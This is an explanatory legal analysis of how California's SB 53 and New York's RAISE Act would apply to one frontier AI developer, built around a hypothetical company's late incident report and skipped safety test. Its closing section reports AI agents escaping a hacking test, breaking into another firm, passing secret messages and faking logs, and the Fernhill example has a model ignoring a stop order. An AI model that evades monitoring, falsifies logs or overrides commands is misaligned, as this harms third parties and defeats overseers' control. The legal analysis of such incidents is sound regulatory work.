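# When California and New York enforce their frontier AI laws against the same developer

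## The two state laws and the offices that enforce them

California and New York each have a law on the safety practices of the few companies that train the most powerful AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, or "the California act") has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act, or "the New York act") takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two acts impose nearly the same duties on the same companies, and each state's attorney general can sue a company that violates that state's act. Congress has not enacted a comparable law.

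Because the two acts overlap, one false statement could lead to two lawsuits. Suppose a developer claims on its website, which people in both states can read, that it ran every safety test it had promised, when it had skipped one. From January, California's attorney general could sue over that claim under one act and New York's under the other, each seeking a separate penalty. Neither would need the other's consent, and they might disagree about whether the claim was misleading enough to matter.

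An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer. In California and New York, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor; Rob Bonta holds the office in California and Letitia James in New York. Their work against companies is mostly civil. Their lawyers demand documents and testimony, then drop the matter, settle it, or sue for money penalties and court orders. Under these two acts, that decision matters more than usual because customers and competitors cannot sue instead. Only the attorney general may sue for the penalty in the California act, and the New York act expressly gives private persons no right to sue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes.

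### Which companies, and which dangers

The outcome of a case can depend on any word in the definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) introduced them, and New York's lawmakers later adopted the main ones almost unchanged.

A *foundation model* is an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. It is also a *frontier model* if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a model can exceed the threshold after its original training run has ended.

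A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it, so a developer with no revenue of its own can still be large if its affiliates' revenue exceeds the threshold.

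Most of the duties depend on the definition of *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The California act does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage. The definition also excludes the risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere.

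The last term is *critical safety incident*, an event that a developer must report to the state. The California act lists four:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
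- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth is the most likely to apply to a failure that a laboratory catches early because, unlike the first and third, it does not require that somebody be hurt.

### What a developer must do

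The central duty is that each large frontier developer must write and publish a *safety framework* (called a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. In California, the framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the precautions that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

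The company must also comply with what it has published. The developer, rather than the act, decides what level of capability is dangerous and how to test for it, and is then bound by those decisions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the California act into practice, explains that lawmakers left the design of safety practices to companies because companies hold most of the technical expertise, but required them to disclose the evidence and gave public bodies the means to check it. As a result, the same conduct can be illegal for one company and legal for another, because only the first had promised to act differently.

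Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer *deploys* a model when it makes the model available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so lending a model to an outside tester does not by itself require a report. Large frontier developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, though these do not have to be public.

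Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York allows them much less time than California does.

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. For a large frontier developer, the ban also covers statements about whether it is following its own framework. The California act excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator who doubts a redaction knows that an unredacted copy should exist.

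Several duties in California's law apply to smaller frontier developers, but its penalty section mentions only large ones. A large frontier developer is liable to a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. New York's law has the same gap, at least for suits by the attorney general, which EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes as actions against large frontier developers.

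### How New York's act came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed its bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California's legislature passed SB 53. The New York bill was also much stricter than California's. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December on the condition, which lawmakers had accepted, that they rewrite it in the new year through what New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Senate passed the amending bill on 28 January 2026, the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

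According to the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amendment repealed all of Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which contained the December version, and replaced it with a new article. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes what changed.

| | New York's original text | New York act since March 2026 |
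|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those spending over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in all | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates |
| Harm in view | "Critical harm": 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
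| Central document | Safety and security protocol | Safety framework |
| Report on each new model | Not required | Required |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | A dedicated section | Removed |

New York moved to California's position in every row except the last, since the California act does protect certain employees who report dangers. New York also borrowed from California's preamble. Both legislatures declare that they intend to create more transparency, and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. Unlike California, New York limits its act to models with a link to the state, sets higher penalties for repeat violations and requires large developers to register. Much of the commentary on the RAISE Act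 from before the amendment describes audits and a deployment ban that never took effect.

California's lawmakers appear not to have amended the state's frontier AI act in the 2026 session, but they did pass two bills on AI auditing. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the first sets criteria for designating independent organizations that verify AI systems, and the second requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) ranks both among the session's most discussed bills.

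Changes to the act itself are still only proposals. On 18 November the governor's office released proposals for mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, state authority to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Some of these could become law by 2027, so anyone preparing a case then should check the current code first.

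Illinois has enacted a third such law, also built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the California act inspired both the New York and Illinois laws.

### Who receives the reports and who can sue

Each state divides the work between an office that collects information and an attorney general who goes to court.

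In California, developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), along with confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review what developers report, and it may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Every year from 2027, it must publish anonymized figures on the incidents it has reviewed. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will usually know less about an incident than the state does. Cal OES cannot sue for the act's penalty.

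That power belongs to the attorney general. Under the California act, employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may take their concerns to him, and their employer may not punish them for it or forbid it by contract. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act can go to him even if nothing has yet gone wrong.

New York's original text would have sent reports to the state's own emergency agency, the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The amendment sends them instead to the Department of Financial Services, a regulator that already receives cyber incident reports from the firms it supervises. The department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is responsible. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January.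 They must file a statement listing their corporate names, New York addresses, certain beneficial owners and contact persons, renew it at least every two years, and pay a fee toward the cost of oversight. A large frontier developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

DIGIT has more power than Cal OES because it can write rules and can itself penalize certain failures to register or pay. But it depends on the attorney general to enforce the main duties. According to EconoTimes, DIGIT runs registration and incident reporting, while James's office brings civil actions over missing reports and false statements. DIGIT may share the reports it receives with her. New York has no counterpart to California's protection for safety staff. James nevertheless urged AI workers in September to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's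 whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wish, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

### The new enforcement staff

Both attorneys general have announced specialist staff, though James's announcement is more specific. On 17 November 2026 she created the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which will lead enforcement of the New York act. Its head is Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The office was still hiring about six weeks before the act took effect.

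Besides its work on frontier models, ASSET will help enforce laws on chatbots that encounter suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. It will also lend technical expertise to the office's other investigations. Complaints about chatbots and intimate images have identifiable victims, and they may well take up more of the unit's time than safety frameworks do.

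Bonta described his plans earlier and more loosely. In an interview on 17 February 2026, he said he was building an AI accountability program (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Newswav's version of the interview, *California builds AI oversight unit, presses xAI investigation*, calls it the "AI oversight, accountability and regulation programme" and mentions a bill, then before the legislature, that would require the office to develop AI expertise. Bonta's examples of unacceptable conduct were chatbots that hold sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to commit suicide, rather than anything close to catastrophic risk.

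His office has since sued a frontier developer. The suit, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, concerns an incident in which the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the legal grounds as public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both can be used against any kind of company, and the California act still allows their use against AI developers because its duties add to those in other laws.

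## Checking whether one act breaks both laws

New York's lawmakers copied most of California's wording, so conduct that breaks one act will usually break the other. To find the exceptions, a lawyer in either attorney general's office can work through four questions:

1. Is the company a large frontier developer in both states?
2. Does the model have the link to New York that the New York act requires?
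3. Did the conduct happen on or after 1 January 2027?
4. Is it a breach for which each attorney general may sue?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, at most one state has a case under its frontier AI act, although the other may still have a claim under its general laws.

Fernhill AI, a hypothetical company, has its only office in San Francisco. It sells access to its one frontier model to customers across the United States, including New York.

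### The size of the company

Both acts currently define "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" the same way. Fernhill used 0.9 × 10^26 operations in its model's original training run and another 0.3 × 10^26 in later reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier developer, although the original run alone would not have. In 2026, Fernhill had revenue of $300 million and its parent company had $450 million. Their combined revenue exceeds $500 million, so Fernhill is a large frontier developer throughout 2027.

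A company's status can change every January because the revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A case about conduct in March 2027 therefore requires the company's revenue figures for 2026.

Fernhill's customers are outside both acts, whatever their size. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended New York act, explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers.

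Neither act makes a company publish its training compute or its revenue, so an investigator may have to demand the figures. New York's register could make this unnecessary, because DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. A company that files a statement in effect accepts that it meets New York's definition, and California's lawyers could use the filing as evidence too, since California's definition is identical. However, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that in mid-November the portal was behind a login and the state's announcement named no covered company.

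The two definitions may not stay identical. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) predicts that the act's scope will change over time as a result, but the legislature would have to pass any change. If California alone raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, its act would no longer cover Fernhill, but New York's still would.

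### The model's link to New York

The New York act covers a frontier model only if a company develops or deploys it at least partly in the state, or if it is at least partly "operating" there. It does not matter where the company is based or where someone is hurt. Fernhill has no office in New York, but it deploys its model there by making it available to New York customers. If that model injures someone in Oakland, Fernhill must report the injury to both New York and California.

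The statute covers a model that a company trains partly in a New York data center, or runs there for its own purposes, even if nobody in the state can buy access to it. DWT describes the link to New York more narrowly, as covering developers that make their models available in the state.

Unreleased models are the most likely to lack the link to New York. Suppose Fernhill trains a new model in California and lets only its San Francisco staff use it. If that model injures someone during internal use, Fernhill has to report the injury only to California. But if one employee logs in from Brooklyn, New York could argue that the model is partly "operating" there, a word New York's act does not define.

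California's act states no such link. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, that California does not expressly limit its act to developers based there, and that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other places. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the act may therefore apply beyond the state's borders. A court might still require some connection with California before penalizing a company based elsewhere. Fernhill could not raise that objection because it works in San Francisco.

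### Exemptions that only one act has

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed group that provides computing power for research, and its associated institute. California has no equivalent exemption. A large university can have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a New York university that trained a frontier model for research could fall under California's act but not New York's.

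California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. New York's act has no matching clause. If a defense contract forbade Fernhill to disclose an incident on a military system, Fernhill would not have to report the incident to Cal OES. A lawyer could easily miss this exemption because it is in section 5 of the bill, not in the code sections that contain the developer's duties. Section 5 also provides that California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it, but this makes little practical difference between the states because valid federal law would override New York's act too.

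New York also lets a large frontier developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm in a catastrophic risk or an incident. Fernhill could use this argument to blame a contractor for an injury, but not to defend against a charge that Fernhill reported the injury late.

None of these provisions takes Fernhill outside either act: it is not a university and has no federal contracts.

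### The date of the conduct

Of the two states, only California can bring a case under its frontier AI act over conduct in 2026. It is less clear whether New York can also bring a case when that conduct continues into 2027. If a developer posts a false statement in December and leaves it on its website, New York would have to argue that keeping it there in January amounts to making it again. New York would not need that argument if the developer repeated the statement in January.

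An incident can also straddle the date the New York act takes effect. Suppose a developer has good reason on 30 December 2026 to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and confirms it on 4 January 2027. The act is in force only on the second date, and one of its two reporting deadlines runs from confirmation. The developer could dispute whether it owes New York a report, though filing one within three days of confirmation would be a small burden.

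All of Fernhill's conduct described below takes place in February and March 2027, when both acts apply.

### The duties side by side

The two penalty sections list the same four failures, which concern required documents, forbidden statements, incident reports and the developer's own framework. Both lists leave out some duties, such as the duty under both acts to keep the unredacted version of a published document.

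The table compares the duties in the texts from the California Legislature and the New York State Senate.

| Duty | California act | New York act | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Slightly stricter in New York |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Publish before or at deployment | Publish before or at deployment | Same |
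| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts | Stricter in New York |
| Incident report | To Cal OES within 15 days of discovery | To DIGIT within 72 hours of a determination or a reasonable belief | Stricter in New York |
| Warning of imminent danger to life or of serious injury | To a suitable authority within 24 hours | To a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same |
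| False or misleading statements | Forbidden, except for reasonable statements in good faith | Forbidden, except for reasonable statements in good faith | Same |
| Registration | No duty | File a disclosure statement and pay a share of DIGIT's costs | New York only |
| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | Required | No duty | California only |

The two laws differ only slightly in what they require of frameworks. Gluck suggests that California's "approaches" and New York's "handles" may mean the same in practice, though "handles" might indicate that New York expects more description of what the company actually does. New York's words "in detail" could matter more. A framework that covers outside testing in two vague sentences might satisfy California but not New York, in which case only New York could sue over it.

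A developer could break New York's act by handling its internal-use summaries the same way in both states. Fernhill may tell Cal OES in writing that it will send the summaries every six months, as long as that is reasonable, but it needs DIGIT's agreement to use the same schedule in New York. If it switches to six months in both states without that agreement, it misses a deadline only in New York. DWT advises large developers to consider negotiating a less frequent schedule with the department.

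DIGIT is mainly responsible for enforcing registration. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day the company fails to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in one. James might also argue that the statement is a document the company had to "transmit", which would let her seek the larger penalties herself. Bonta has no corresponding claim.

California's protection for safety staff is in the Labor Code, outside the chapter that the penalty section covers. A company that punishes an employee for reporting a danger therefore doesn't face the act's civil penalty, though the employee can sue. The Labor Code also defines a critical safety incident slightly more widely, including a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. An investigator checking whether a company had to report an incident should use the Business and Professions Code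 definition, which covers such a theft only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Either state's office may adopt regulations that let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. If only one office accepted a standard, a developer that relied on it would still have to file an ordinary report with the other state.

### When Fernhill had to report

Fernhill's own staff use its model to run equipment in a San Francisco laboratory. The model keeps a machine moving after an operator orders it to stop, and a technician is hurt. The staff shut the machine down, and the danger passes. At first, they do not know whether the model failed to follow the order or the machine's software malfunctioned.

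By noon on Monday 1 March 2027, Fernhill has facts from its logs that support a reasonable belief that it lost control of the model and that this caused the injury. It confirms this on 10 March and reports the incident to both states on 20 March.

The injury makes this a critical safety incident. One injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. Without the injury, the loss of control would probably not have qualified. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

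Fernhill did not owe anyone a 24-hour warning, because it did not discover that the incident posed an imminent risk. The ordinary deadlines depend on when the clock starts:

| Event that starts the clock | New York's 72 hours end | California's 15 days end | Fernhill's report of 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief, noon on 1 March | Noon on 4 March | 16 March | Late in both states |
| Confirmation, 10 March | 13 March | 25 March | Late in New York, on time in California |

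New York's act starts the reporting clock at the developer's determination "or" its reasonable belief. The better reading is that the earlier of the two counts, because otherwise a developer could always wait for its determination and never have to act on a reasonable belief. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Hochul's memorandum on signing the December version mentioned only the determination, and a developer might cite that memorandum to argue for the later date. But the act explicitly includes reasonable belief, and its text should outweigh a description in a memorandum. Fernhill's report was late on either reading, since it missed even the later deadline by a week.

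Whether Fernhill broke California's act depends on when it discovered the incident. Developers have 15 days to report from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the act does not define discovery. If Fernhill discovered the incident on 1 March, its report was four days late. If it discovered the incident on 10 March, it reported five days before the deadline and broke only New York's act.

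Bonta's lawyers could make several arguments for 1 March. The legislature wrote that timely reports let the government respond to emerging dangers, and it told courts to read the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The 24-hour warning depends on what a developer "discovers". If discovery required a finished investigation, a company could keep quiet about a continuing danger until it was certain. An early report also doesn't have to be complete, because the developer may amend it when it learns more.

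Fernhill would reply that suspecting an event is not the same as discovering it. On 1 March it knew that someone was hurt, but the cause was still only probable, and the injury would not have been a critical safety incident if a faulty machine alone had caused it. Fernhill could add that New York's lawmakers had California's text when they rewrote their act and still used a separate clause for reasonable belief, which suggests that "discovering" alone does not include it. But New York's choice in 2026 is weak evidence of what California's legislature meant in 2025. The arguments for 1 March look somewhat stronger, since Fernhill's reading would reward a slow investigation, but a California court could accept either reading.

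### Whether a prompt New York report would settle California's date

Suppose instead that Fernhill had reported to New York on time, on the morning of 4 March, but still waited until 20 March to tell California. Under the California act, a filing in another state does not start the 15-day period. The New York report would still be strong evidence that Fernhill had discovered the incident by then. Through its reporting mechanism, DIGIT must ask for the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a term that both acts define in the same words for this purpose. Fernhill would therefore have explained in writing on 4 March why the event met California's definition, and would have to persuade a California court that it had not yet discovered the incident.

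Fernhill could preserve some of the defense by wording its report carefully. It might write that it had a reasonable belief, that it had not established the cause, and that it was reporting only because New York requires reports at that stage. The report would prove what Fernhill knew on 4 March but leave open whether that knowledge counts as discovery. A report that simply described the event as a loss of control would be much harder to reconcile with that defense.

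Even an unqualified report would not necessarily set the discovery date at 4 March. It would show that Fernhill had the facts by then, but internal messages could show that it had them on 1 March. The difference would matter if Fernhill had reported to California on 18 March, which is within 15 days of 4 March but not of 1 March.

California might never see the New York report. New York's public records law exempts such reports, and DIGIT may share them with other government bodies but does not have to. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel between states, which would make it harder for a developer to give two states different dates.

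A developer can avoid the dispute by sending both states the same report at the same time. Both acts require the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A company that has prepared a report for New York within 72 hours has little left to write for California, so developers will probably use New York's deadline for both.

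### Two more breaches

Fernhill's other two breaches happened before the accident. In its safety framework, Fernhill promised that before it released any new or substantially modified model, outside evaluators would test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. On 15 February 2027 it released a substantially modified version of its model without that test, because the evaluators were not available until March. Its transparency report accurately summarized the assessments it did carry out. On 22 February Fernhill announced on its website that it had followed its framework in full.

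Skipping the test breaks both laws in the same way, because Fernhill had promised to run it. Neither attorney general has to show that the model was dangerous or that the test would have found anything.

Fernhill could have changed the promise before the release. Both acts allow 30 days to publish a material change, so a developer's current framework can differ from its published one during that time. If Fernhill had dropped the test internally on 10 February, it could have argued that it complied with its framework as modified, even though the public could still read the old promise on release day. An attorney general would answer that the published framework is the binding one. Fernhill cannot use this argument because it made no change.

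The announcement is a separate breach, because it was a false statement about compliance with the framework. Either state would excuse the statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith. If the employee who wrote the announcement believed that the test had taken place but never asked the safety team, the statement might be honest but unreasonable. The evidence would be the same in both states, but a court in each would judge it separately.

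Fernhill therefore breached New York's law in three ways: it filed the report late, skipped the test and made a false announcement. California can bring the same claims over the test and the announcement, but its claim over the report depends on the date of discovery. That date could change what Fernhill owes, since each state sets its penalties per violation.

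## Reading the words the two laws leave undefined

Fernhill's laboratory accident is a critical safety incident only if Fernhill lost control of its model, and neither act defines "loss of control". If the phrase covers any case where a model keeps going after an order to stop, Fernhill had to report the accident to both states. If it covers only a model that nobody can stop, Fernhill may not have had to report it to either, because its staff did shut the machine down. Several other terms that could decide a case are also undefined. The page on California's act from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* refers readers to the bill's text for more information.

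Bonta and James could disagree about an undefined term because the two acts are worded differently, in which case each may be reading his or her own act correctly. More often, the wording is identical and they disagree about what it means. A developer can find differences in wording by comparing the acts, but it may learn of a disagreement over identical words only when one state sues and the other does not.

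### Where the texts differ

The difference most likely to matter is what starts the reporting period. In New York, "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" are enough to start it, while California's period starts at discovery. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025), a law firm's comparison of California's act with New York's December version, concludes that California does not require a developer to report an incident it reasonably believes occurred but has not confirmed. That reading supports Fernhill's argument for the later discovery date.

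New York's phrase raises two questions, one of which is whose knowledge counts. Suppose an engineer opened Fernhill's logs at noon on Saturday 27 February and told nobody, and the safety team first saw them at noon on Monday 1 March. If any employee's knowledge counts as the company's, the 72 hours ended at noon on Tuesday. If only the knowledge of the people responsible for safety counts, they ended at noon on Thursday. A report filed on Wednesday would be late on the broad reading and on time on the narrow one.

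The other question is how strong the evidence must be. A "reasonable belief" might require that an incident more likely than not occurred, or only that the evidence gives a serious reason to think it did. If the logs had made a model failure and a software fault equally likely, the reporting period would have started only under the weaker standard.

A developer might also argue that it never believed a critical safety incident had occurred, because it read "loss of control" narrowly. That argument should fail if that reading was wrong, because New York's clause depends on the facts the developer learned, whatever legal conclusion it drew from them.

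California's legislature also told courts to construe its act liberally. New York's act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such instruction, and this difference could affect how courts read the words the acts share. James could still argue for a broad reading from the purposes in the preamble, but Bonta can point to an express command. In a close case, courts in the two states could give the same phrase different meanings while each follows its own legislature.

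The other difference is New York's clause letting a developer blame another person or factor for a harm. A developer might cite it to argue that in New York a model "materially contributes" to a harm only if it is the main cause. The argument is weak because the clause protects a defense and doesn't change any definition.

### Three uses of "materially"

Both acts use "materially" in the same three important phrases. The word measures something different in each phrase, so settling its meaning in one would not settle it in the others.

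| Phrase in both acts | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Conduct that changes sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "materially false or misleading statement" | The truth would have affected what an official, customer or member of the public did | The falsehood is more than trivial | A company announces full compliance, but gave its outside testers nine days instead of the promised ten |
| "materially contribute" to mass harm | The harm would not happen without the model | The model makes the harm noticeably easier or more likely | A model helps a group with one step in making a weapon, when the group could have found a human expert |
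| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The event itself brings mass harm closer | The event reveals that the danger is greater than the developer had thought | A model hides its activity from the developer's monitors while doing harmless work |

To decide whether a false statement is material, lawyers will probably borrow from securities law, where courts ask whether a reasonable investor would have considered the fact important. The frontier AI acts have no obvious equivalent of the investor. Both preambles mention giving "the government and the public" accurate information, so the best substitute may be an official or citizen trying to judge how safe a model is. Fernhill's announcement would be material by that standard, because that person would want to know that nobody outside the company had tested whether the new version could carry out cyberattacks. The missing tenth day of testing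 is a harder case. James might treat any false claim of full compliance as material in itself, while Bonta might want some sign that the extra day could have made a difference.

Because the definition of catastrophic risk includes the phrase "materially contribute," the meaning of that phrase affects both what a company has to put in its safety framework and what it may say in public. If Fernhill knows that its model can help with one difficult step in making a weapon, a statement that the model poses no catastrophic risk might be true on the narrow reading and false on the broad one.

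New York's December version had a more detailed test. According to DLA Piper, a developer could be responsible for harm inflicted by another person if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" and the developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented that person's conduct. The March amendment removed this test. A developer could argue that "materially contribute" means the same thing, and James could answer that lawmakers deliberately chose a lower standard. Neither argument is strong, because New York's lawmakers were copying California's definition and may not have considered the wording.

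### "Loss of control"

On the narrow reading, a developer loses control when it can no longer stop or direct the model. The broad reading also includes cases where the model acts against instructions for long enough to hurt someone.

The broad reading has some support in California's legislative history. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers days before the bill passed, describes loss of control as models operating harmfully "without the direct control of a human overseer". One of its examples is a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing, even though people could easily switch it off. But the committee gave its examples in a general discussion of AI risks, not to explain the reporting duty.

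A developer would answer that "loss" suggests control is gone completely, not that one command has failed. It could add that the broad reading turns ordinary accidents into critical safety incidents. For example, the developer might have to file a report in both states if a delivery robot driven by its frontier model brakes late and bruises a pedestrian.

For Fernhill, the broad reading seems better. The definition requires only that the loss cause an injury, not that it last for any particular time, and the technician was hurt while the model was ignoring an order. The staff shut down the machine afterward, which limited the harm but did not prevent it. Still, a careful lawyer could reach the opposite conclusion from the same words. If James chose the broad reading and Bonta the narrow one, Fernhill's late report would break only New York's act, even if Fernhill had discovered everything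 on 1 March.

### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

California has already had a public dispute about the incident list. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow's conclusion is easy to defend on three of the list's four items.

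The item on **access to model weights** requires a death or bodily injury. No reports mention either, so it would not apply even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights.

**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The natural reading of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is that it requires mass casualties or enormous damage, because a catastrophic risk must be a risk of harm on that scale. A broader reading would cover any harm from a listed kind of danger, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A catastrophic risk must also be foreseeable, and *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's later lawsuit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But the broader reading would also cover minor property damage by a model that escaped control, and there would then be little point in requiring an injury for a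 loss of control.

**Loss of control.** CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), records two descriptions of the same events. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, spoke of a loss of control, while OpenAI's John Lindsay called the setting "controlled internal testing". Without an injury, the reporting duty is the same under either description.

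The item on deception of the developer requires no injury, and it is the only one under which OpenAI might have owed a report. Each of its several elements is open to argument.

| Element | For reporting | Against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" | The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs | Exploiting a software flaw and using stolen credentials do not deceive OpenAI |
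| "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | False logs make monitoring less reliable | The agents were trying to get the answers to a test |
| Outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | The test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI | The events began inside a safety evaluation |
| "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | The agents attacked another company without human direction | The intrusion was far from causing mass harm |

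In the act's evaluation exclusion, "this behavior" refers to using deception to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so a test qualifies only if its designers meant to provoke such deception. Some accounts still treat the exclusion as decisive, including KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which describes the act as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. The exclusion should not apply unless OpenAI had also designed the test to provoke deception.

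The evidence of deception is stronger now than when Snow testified. Mission Local attributes the findings about secret messages and false logs to a report that METR, an AI research nonprofit, published in late August. Cal OES may have known more in private, but it gave its conclusion publicly before the best evidence against that conclusion was public.

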